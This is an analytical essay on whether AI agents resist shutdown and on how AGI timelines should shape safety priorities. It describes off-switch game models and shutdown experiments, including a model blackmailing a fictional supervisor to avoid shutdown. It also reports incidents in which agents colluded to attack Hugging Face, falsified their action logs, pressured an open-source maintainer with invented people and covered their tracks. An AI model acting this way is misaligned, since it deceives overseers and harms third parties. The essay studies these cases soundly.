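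Thorstad replies that a request can change a preference. His dog would rather eat the things it finds on a walk, but drops them when told to. A request to stop gives an agent evidence that something may be wrong, which lowers the value it expects from carrying on. And an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish between obeying those wishes and tampering with the shutdown button.

Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still heed an urgent warning about a catastrophe.

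Thornley's own remedy is to build agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and that try only to do well in whatever time they have. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to behave this way in simple grid games where they collected coins. Thorstad objects that such agents collect fewer coins on average than ordinary ones. If a short run yields one coin and a longer run yields two, an ordinary agent takes the longer run, while an agent with no preference picks at random and averages 1.5 coins. If the longer run yielded 100 coins, the agent with no preference would average only 50.5.

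Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and thinks researchers should find out how serious shutdown resistance is before they accept the loss. It would be small for many jobs, though, because an agent loses these coins only when it can choose how long to run, and its operators would usually decide that.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows that an agent can have an incentive to let people keep its off switch if it aims to do what they want but is unsure what that is. In the paper's model, a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off.

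Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Deferring is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains from having an off switch, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

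This incentive disappears if the robot is certain whether its action is good and the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

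A robot that is certain of +10 loses 1 on average by deferring, because one time in ten the human will switch it off for no good reason. With these payoffs, the robot defers only when it estimates that it is more likely than the human to be wrong. That rule would be sensible if the robot's confidence were always justified, but an overconfident robot would bypass the human in the cases where it most needed correction.

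Later work made the model more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved it for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, showed that an AI dealing with a fallible human will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

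Uncertainty does not guarantee that an AI will defer to humans, however. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each know things the other does not, and giving either of them more information can make the AI defer less. For example, an assistant may know that a command is safe even though it looks dangerous to the person watching, which gives the assistant a reason not to ask.

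Another approach makes obedience a separate requirement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the game and requires that, once the human gives it, the AI always prefer some alternative to blocking shutdown. An agent that put obedience above everything else would meet this requirement, but it would also shut down for anyone who could fake the instruction.

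### Amodei's objection

All these models describe agents that weigh outcomes and choose the best. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei objected that people mistake such reasoning about incentives for proof. The reasoning assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that real AI systems are much more complicated and learn a range of humanlike personas from text. Amodei still thought some systems might become dangerous, but he did not think the theory showed they must.

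The best reply is that an agent can resist shutdown without having a single lifelong goal. It only has to prefer finishing its work to stopping at the moment someone asks it to stop. Bengio adds that a model can learn from imitating people to be reluctant to be replaced.

Reinforcement learning may also make models more single-minded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions favored what the grader wanted more strongly. This showed that training can strengthen one motive at the expense of others, which makes the simple theory somewhat more relevant to real models than Amodei suggests. The experiment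 did not test whether models resist shutdown or exceed their tasks.

### The first shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown test. As Thorstad describes it, they gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that switched it off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

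Clearer instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when they said the instruction to comply took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind blamed much of this behaviour on ambiguity. The models were told to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and it was unclear how they should do both. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the stated reason for the shutdown was that the models would be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. That reason would have given a model that wanted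 to survive more cause to resist.

These experiments show that models sometimes prioritize an assigned task over a request to stop, especially when the request is unclear, but they are poor evidence of a wish to survive. Thorstad adds that the models had only mathematics problems to finish, so the results show little about what models would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is stronger evidence of self-preservation. A model working for a fictional company read emails indicating that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, and did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test.

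This was clearly shutdown resistance, because the model blackmailed a fictional person to avoid being shut down. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way to prevent it, and a model at work would rarely find evidence of a supervisor's affair alongside news of its own shutdown. The result therefore shows what the model could do in an extreme situation, but the rate doesn't predict how often it would do so in ordinary use. In another version, the model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. A model may therefore look safer than it is when it recognizes that it is being tested.

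### Tests of the models of 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) is a newer set of shutdown tests that uses records of ordinary work instead of invented stories. Each test inserts a request to stop into a record of an agent working on a programming task, then has a model continue from there. The study tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six different requests at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

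When the agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a shutdown request came from their real operator, they failed to stop in about 2% of tests overall. The rate was 0.8% on software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' recorded sessions. Failing to stop included postponing the shutdown, refusing it, and carrying on with the task.

In another experiment on the command-line tasks, the researchers removed the signature check and hid false shutdown requests in files and data that the agents read. The right response to these requests was to keep working.

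| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 looked disobedient until the signature check was added, but became perfectly obedient with it. It had apparently refused because anyone could have written the message, which is what a company would want when a stranger tries to interfere with its agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost everyone. A shutdown test that provides no way to verify the request therefore can't distinguish resistance from reasonable suspicion.

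Verification did not remove the problem completely. Across all three collections, agents confirmed that the request was genuine but still failed to stop in about one test in 200. Such cases made up 61% of the failures to stop on the developers' sessions. Some failures were trivial. In 18.5% of those on the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

The reasons agents gave mostly concerned their work or the request itself. In 39% of failures on the command-line tasks, the agent questioned whether the request was genuine, and in 22% it claimed that the task came first. Kimi K3 received a warning that it had used 95% of its budget and had to stop, and treated this as a reason to "quickly apply the fix". In another test, it confirmed the request but asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted".

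Agents were most willing to stop when told that the task had been cancelled. If they had been resisting shutdown in order to survive, cancelling the task should have made little difference. This pattern does not depend on the models' stated reasons, which may not be their real ones. It suggests that the agents were mainly trying to finish their tasks, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and gives little sign of a separate drive to survive.

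The pattern of which models resisted fits the theory less well. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, resisted most overall, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost always complied. In Palisade's earlier test, the most capable models resisted most. So resistance need not grow with capability if developers train against it. But *ShutdownMod* cannot separate the effects of capability and safety training, because the companies that make the strongest models may also do more of that training.

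The tests also measure only whether an agent obeys a request. Ignoring a request to stop does not show that an agent would disable a shutdown switch. On the two benchmark collections, the researchers did not run the commands that the agents wrote. In most real deployments, an operator could end the program without asking the agent.

Google tested its Gemini 4 Argon model for a different threat to human control, sabotage of safety monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the model did not sabotage monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The first result is reassuring about Argon's willingness to undermine monitoring, but it does not show how the model would respond to a shutdown order.

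### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way, though nobody had intended this.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, describes what followed. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. These 700 had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers they had reached the wrong way. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's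 systems how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

This went far beyond the task, because the instructions allowed only the specified flaw. The agents often recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. A few set themselves limits. When one agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

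METR did not investigate whether the agents would have resisted shutdown, and it reported no case in which they did. Some of its findings are evidence against a strong drive to survive. Agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that the others would learn something. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to give up its run, calling the sacrifice "rational" because its own prospects were already poor. Most of these volunteers had little to lose, because they thought they had already failed or were about to run out of budget.

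The same willingness could make a group of agents harder to stop. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to another with more budget left, which then directed hundreds of others. Switching off the first agent would not have ended the project. On 12 July many of the agents, including the main organizers of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside had ended their runs, and the attack then faded. This suggests that people can still halt such a group by stopping enough of it at once. It does not show that the agents would have accepted an order to stop, because they seem to have had no warning.

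In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a broader standard than obedience, calling an agent corrigible if it lets people change it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fell short of this standard, even though nobody saw them resist shutdown. At least a fifth of those METR studied were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. They were trying to fool the scorer and rarely showed interest in deceiving people, but people use the same records to decide whether an agent needs to be switched off.

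METR's findings are limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident may be weaker evidence about the models that companies sell.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a smaller incident later that month. It asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure their full abilities, it gave them internet access and turned off filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting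 incident* (2026) confirms that its model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

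The agent exceeded its task and deceived people to get around those who stood in its way, but it did not resist its operators. AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. As with the Hugging Face agents, the off switch worked when people used it without asking first.

The follow-up study is harder to reconcile with Thorstad's optimism about warnings. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

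Thorstad expects an agent to change course once it learns that continuing would do great harm. Mythos 5 could recognize the harm and attack anyway. Nobody in these tests ordered it to stop, and such an order might have worked. But an agent that can convince itself that its victims aren't real might dismiss a warning in the same way.

Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four others in which Claude models entered real companies' systems after a testing partner had incorrectly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search is less reassuring than its size suggests, because the first stage flagged only about 2% of the transcripts for signs of internet access, and an agent without access has little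 chance to attack anyone outside.

### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to separate an agent's wish to finish its task from any wish to keep running. Researchers could tell one group of agents, in messages the agents could verify, that they were about to be shut down permanently and that another system would complete their work. They could tell a second group that their work was cancelled but that they would keep running. An agent that cared only about its task would accept the first message and might resist the second, while an agent that wanted to survive would resist the shutdown and accept the cancellation.

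The agents would also need an opportunity to interfere with the switch, a strong reason to continue, and no sign that they were being tested. If a capable agent understood a genuine order to shut down, knew that others would handle its work well, and still disabled the switch, there would be little doubt that self-preservation can arise in practice. If this happened more often in more capable models that had received the same safety training, the theorists' main prediction would be right.

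Fable 5 stopped every time in 3,000 tests on command-line tasks with a signature check, but that is too few tests to show that resistance is very rare. By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in *n* independent tests are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 0.1% here. A company that sent a million stop requests a day could therefore still see 1,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and more if the tests resembled one another.

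Even that would not settle the question for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could still object that an agent too weak to defeat its operators has a reason to behave well. Researchers would need a way to look inside a model and detect a plan to avoid shutdown. They could first test the method on models that other researchers had secretly trained to hide such a plan. If the method reliably found those plans, and then found none in agents capable of defeating their operators, that would be the best evidence yet that capable agents can be safe to switch off.

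## How soon AGI is expected and how the date changes priorities

Researchers may need years to find a reliable way to detect an AI agent's hidden plan to avoid shutdown, and nobody knows how long they have before an agent could defeat its operators. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another level of capability will arrive, and is best given as probabilities. Well-informed people's timelines range from about a year to several decades, partly because they are forecasting different things.

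### What forecasters expect

Amodei and Hassabis compared timelines at Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Amodei had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a person could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He did not think this prediction would be "that far off", because he expected models that were good at programming and AI research to speed up work on the next generation. Making chips and training models would still take time, so he thought it might take a few years, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

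Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He thought programming and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the results, whereas checking a result in chemistry may require an experiment. He also thought coming up with a new question or theory was much harder than solving an existing problem. AI's mathematical successes later in 2026 fit this distinction, because people had already posed the problems.

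Amodei also guessed in January that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. By September AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, but agents were still far from doing the whole job unaided. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

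Some forecasts concern only AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This is a target rather than a probability. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, puts the chance of such a system at 10% within two years and 50% within five, as Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*

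*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon afterwards. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate was around 2030. At the end of 2024, the median forecast for general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2031, but the question also required a robot that could assemble a model car.

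In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2116. The two questions sound much alike, so the 69-year gap between the answers is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
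| Amodei, January 2026 | AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields | 2026 or 2027, or not much later |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Clune, July 2026 | Self-improving AI | 10% within two years, 50% within five |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | An AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | About 50% within three years |
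| Kokotajlo, late 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| Metaculus, end of 2024 | General AI, including some robotics | 50% by 2031 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |

Christiano's estimate implies a short timeline, since an AI would have to be very capable to take over. The last three forecasts predate the advances of 2026, so they deserve less weight.

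### What the trends show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI calculated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. At the old rate, two months would have added two or three points. OpenAI's next model roughly matched Fable 5.2's score a week later, which makes the jump less likely to have been luck. The index measures how fast models are improving, but no score on it marks AGI, so it cannot be used on its own to predict when AGI will arrive.

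METR's measure of task length comes closer to doing so. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is always much shorter and a better guide to how much work people can hand over without checking it.

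The length of tasks that AI can do, measured by how long they take a person, at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If the faster rate continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do tasks that take a person several months.

The date depends heavily on how fast the horizon doubles. Suppose a model's horizon in December 2026 is one eight-hour day. Reaching four months of work, or about 670 hours, would take a little over six doublings. Models would reach that point in July 2028 if the horizon doubled every three months, and in the second half of 2030 if it doubled every seven.

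A long software task can also be easier for an AI than a short piece of research. In *Import AI 467*, Clark took agents' failure at open-ended AI research as a sign that fully automated AI development could take longer. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has no obvious reason to play down its models. But he had also described MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks an AI to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild one program that METR and Epoch thought would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The AI could check its copy against the original as it worked, but a researcher with a new idea has no original to check against.

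### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result.

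By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output. But OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their results, so eight hours spent on a dead end would count as a full day. The typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. Agents still did very little high-level planning.

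Anthropic tries to measure how much of its research AI does with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is more informative than counting lines of code, but the remaining tasks may be harder to automate, so the share may not keep rising toward 100% at the same rate.

Anthropic also reported that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as they had a few years earlier, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that this showed AI was helpful, not that it had made "a great leap". A discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, helps explain why the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress. If coding took half of a researcher's time and every result needed a fixed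 amount of code, making coding instant would only double the researcher's output of both results and code. If code output has risen eightfold, people must be writing far more of it for each result, perhaps to test ideas they would once have skipped.

Staff surveys are not much better. Anthropic used one in a risk report, and METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their work.

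The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors'.

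All these figures concern well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Small differences in these estimates can have practical consequences. In August Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already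 have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even better machine, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, examined whether this could soon happen. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines such an explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The paper concentrates on better software, because companies can use it almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

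The process would start with a huge increase in labour. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. If an AI uses 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. But the estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI uses all its capacity for research instead of serving customers.

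Better AI would then add to the workforce that builds the next AI. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. In the model, once AI does all the research,

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*ᵏ, where *k* = λ − β

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Chan and colleagues take average historical estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so *k* is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

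The estimate starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The table compares this estimate with two less favourable cases.

| *k* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
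| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| −0.25 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months | 89 months |

Chan and colleagues report historical estimates of the ratio λ/β for three fields of AI research. Progress accelerates only if the ratio is above 1. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the data cannot rule out a ratio below 1, because two of the three 90% intervals extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same period and may have caused some of the progress attributed to researchers. On the other hand, they leave out many improvements that companies make after a model's initial training.

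The 17 months begin only when AI can do all the research, which it cannot do yet. The formula must also fail at some point, because with *k* at 0.39 it gives infinite software quality after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept this, and claim only that an explosion is consistent with the evidence and that the stakes justify preparing for one.

### What could slow it down

Computing power may be the most important limit. Millions of AI researchers would have to share the same chips, both to run themselves and to run their experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, the limit is much weaker. Chan and colleagues think nobody has enough data to tell which is true. Computing power may also become more expensive.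 Clark cites an estimate that a chip able to do a software engineer's job should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price.

The time it takes for one AI to help build a better one also limits how fast AI can advance. Suppose each round of improvement takes six months, and the first three rounds multiply AI's capability by two, then four, then eight. After 18 months, AI would be 64 times as capable, and its progress would still be accelerating. But in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University shows that progress cannot shoot up towards infinity at a particular date unless the rounds rapidly become shorter.

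The length of training runs makes it hard to fit a year of AI software progress into five weeks. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Either each new model would have to be about a hundred times better than the last, or most of the progress would have to come from improving existing models. Companies do improve finished models, but nobody knows how much they can improve them without training a new one.

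Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028, so companies increasingly train models on their own attempts at problems with checkable answers. This works well in programming and mathematics but is harder in biology, where checking an answer can mean running an experiment.

Much AI research is also hard to check. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that "the real gap" was verification, because an AI that cannot tell whether its new idea is good may stall on the first round. AI agents' failures at open-ended research support his view.

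Together, these limits make it seem unlikely that a year's worth of AI progress will happen in five weeks any time soon. They are weaker evidence against several years of progress at two or three times the old pace, which would still bring AGI much sooner than most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected.

### Why the date matters

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two safety projects. Project A takes three years and is worth 1, and Project B takes eight years and is worth 2. Either project is worthless if AGI arrives before it is finished. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within three years and a 70% chance within eight, A has a 70% chance of finishing in time and B has a 30% chance. A is then worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average and B is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the funder should choose A. If AGI were very unlikely to arrive within eight years, B would be worth almost twice as much as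 A.

| Chance of AGI within 3 years | Chance within 8 years | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.5 | 0.6 |

AGI is more likely to come soon in the bottom row than in the top row, yet the slower project, B, is now the better choice. A higher chance of AGI within three years makes A less likely to finish in time, but it does not reduce B's chances any further, because B needs the full eight years anyway. B is better whenever, after three years without AGI, the chance of going another five without it is more than even. A funder therefore needs to know both how likely AGI is to come soon and how likely it is to come much later if it does not.

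Real projects rarely lose all their value at once. If an unfinished B were still worth 0.2 when AGI arrived, its value in the top row would rise to 0.74, slightly more than A's. A half-built inspectorate might well be of some use in an emergency, unlike a half-built vaccine factory.

### Alignment before mathematics

In March 2026 OpenAI made a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years (Heaven 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). OpenAI says it is pursuing this goal partly because automated research could help solve alignment. Its models can also do important new mathematics, so it has to decide how much to use them for alignment and how much for mathematics.

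A short timeline to AGI favours work on alignment over work on mathematics. If OpenAI leaves a mathematical problem until 2030, a better model can probably solve it then at lower cost, and the world loses little by waiting. But a way to align superintelligence is worth far more before anyone builds superintelligence than afterwards. On a long timeline, alignment is less urgent, and the world gains more from mathematics done in the meantime.

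An automated researcher can speed up the development of dangerous AI as well as alignment research. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers need six years to solve alignment and four to build a dangerous AI. If automation doubles the speed of both, they take three years and two, and alignment is still solved too late. If automation doubled only the speed of alignment research, alignment would be solved in three years, one year before the dangerous AI was built.

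OpenAI's argument therefore depends on how much of the automated work goes into safety. Its published figures divide agents' work into stages such as design and analysis, but not into safety and capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their computing power, which would help outsiders judge such claims. OpenAI accepts that the benefits of automated research do not show that rapid self-improvement is a good idea, and admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

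### Whether a pause made sense in 2023

Amodei argues that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023 because researchers can learn more about alignment from today's models. The argument is convincing for laboratory research, since nobody could have studied how agents work together to fool a scorer until agents could do it.

The argument is less convincing for slow institutions such as governments, which can train inspectors, draft laws and develop ways to verify a treaty without a capable model. If everyone had paused for six months in 2023 and progress had then resumed at the same pace, governments would have had six more months to prepare before models reached today's capabilities. They might have wasted that time, since few officials then took AGI seriously, but that political objection is separate from the question of what researchers could learn from weak models.

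Companies could waste a pause today as well. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers used 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. A slowdown would give safety research more time, but not more resources unless companies or governments moved them there.

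### Quick measures and slow institutions

A funder who expects AGI within three years has a good reason to pay for tests of next year's models instead of a doctoral programme whose first students will graduate in five. Governments face a similar choice between reporting rules, which they could introduce fairly quickly, and treaties or new agencies, which would take longer. But if AGI takes longer than expected and everyone keeps choosing quick measures, nobody will have built the slower ones.

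Chan and colleagues instead conclude from short timelines that governments should start building safeguards now, such as defences against engineered diseases. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a government that waits for proof of an intelligence explosion will start too late.

Some quick measures are valuable because they make slow ones possible. Suppose a pacing agreement that takes a year to arrange cuts the chance of AGI within eight years from 70% to 50%. The value of project B then rises from 0.6 to 1. A funder who expects AGI soon might therefore do best to give priority to helping arrange the agreement while also starting B.

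Institutions that are slow to build may also be useful without an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), finm and MacAskill argue that technology would still advance very rapidly even if AI did not improve itself and companies soon stopped adding computing power. If they are right, a better system for approving medicines or controlling dangerous materials would be worth having almost regardless of when AGI arrives.

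### Whether short timelines bring AGI sooner

Critics worry that people use short timelines to justify rushing, and that the rush then makes those timelines come true. A laboratory that expects a rival to build AGI in three years has a reason to spend more now, and its spending gives the rival a reason to do the same. Forecasts also attract money. Clune and his co-founders raised more than $650 million within months for a company that aims to build self-improving AI, and Schlak observes that a 50% chance of success within five years sounds like a worthwhile bet to an investor.

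If forecasts of AGI affect how fast companies work, more than one forecast could be accurate, just as a forecast of a bank run can cause one. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within three years if companies think it is far away, but a 50% chance if they think it is close and hurry. A forecast of 30% would be right if everyone believed it, and so would a forecast of 50%. A company's target is even more likely to influence the result, because its staff organize their work around it. OpenAI, for example, announced its goal of an automated research intern a year in advance and then spent the year building one.

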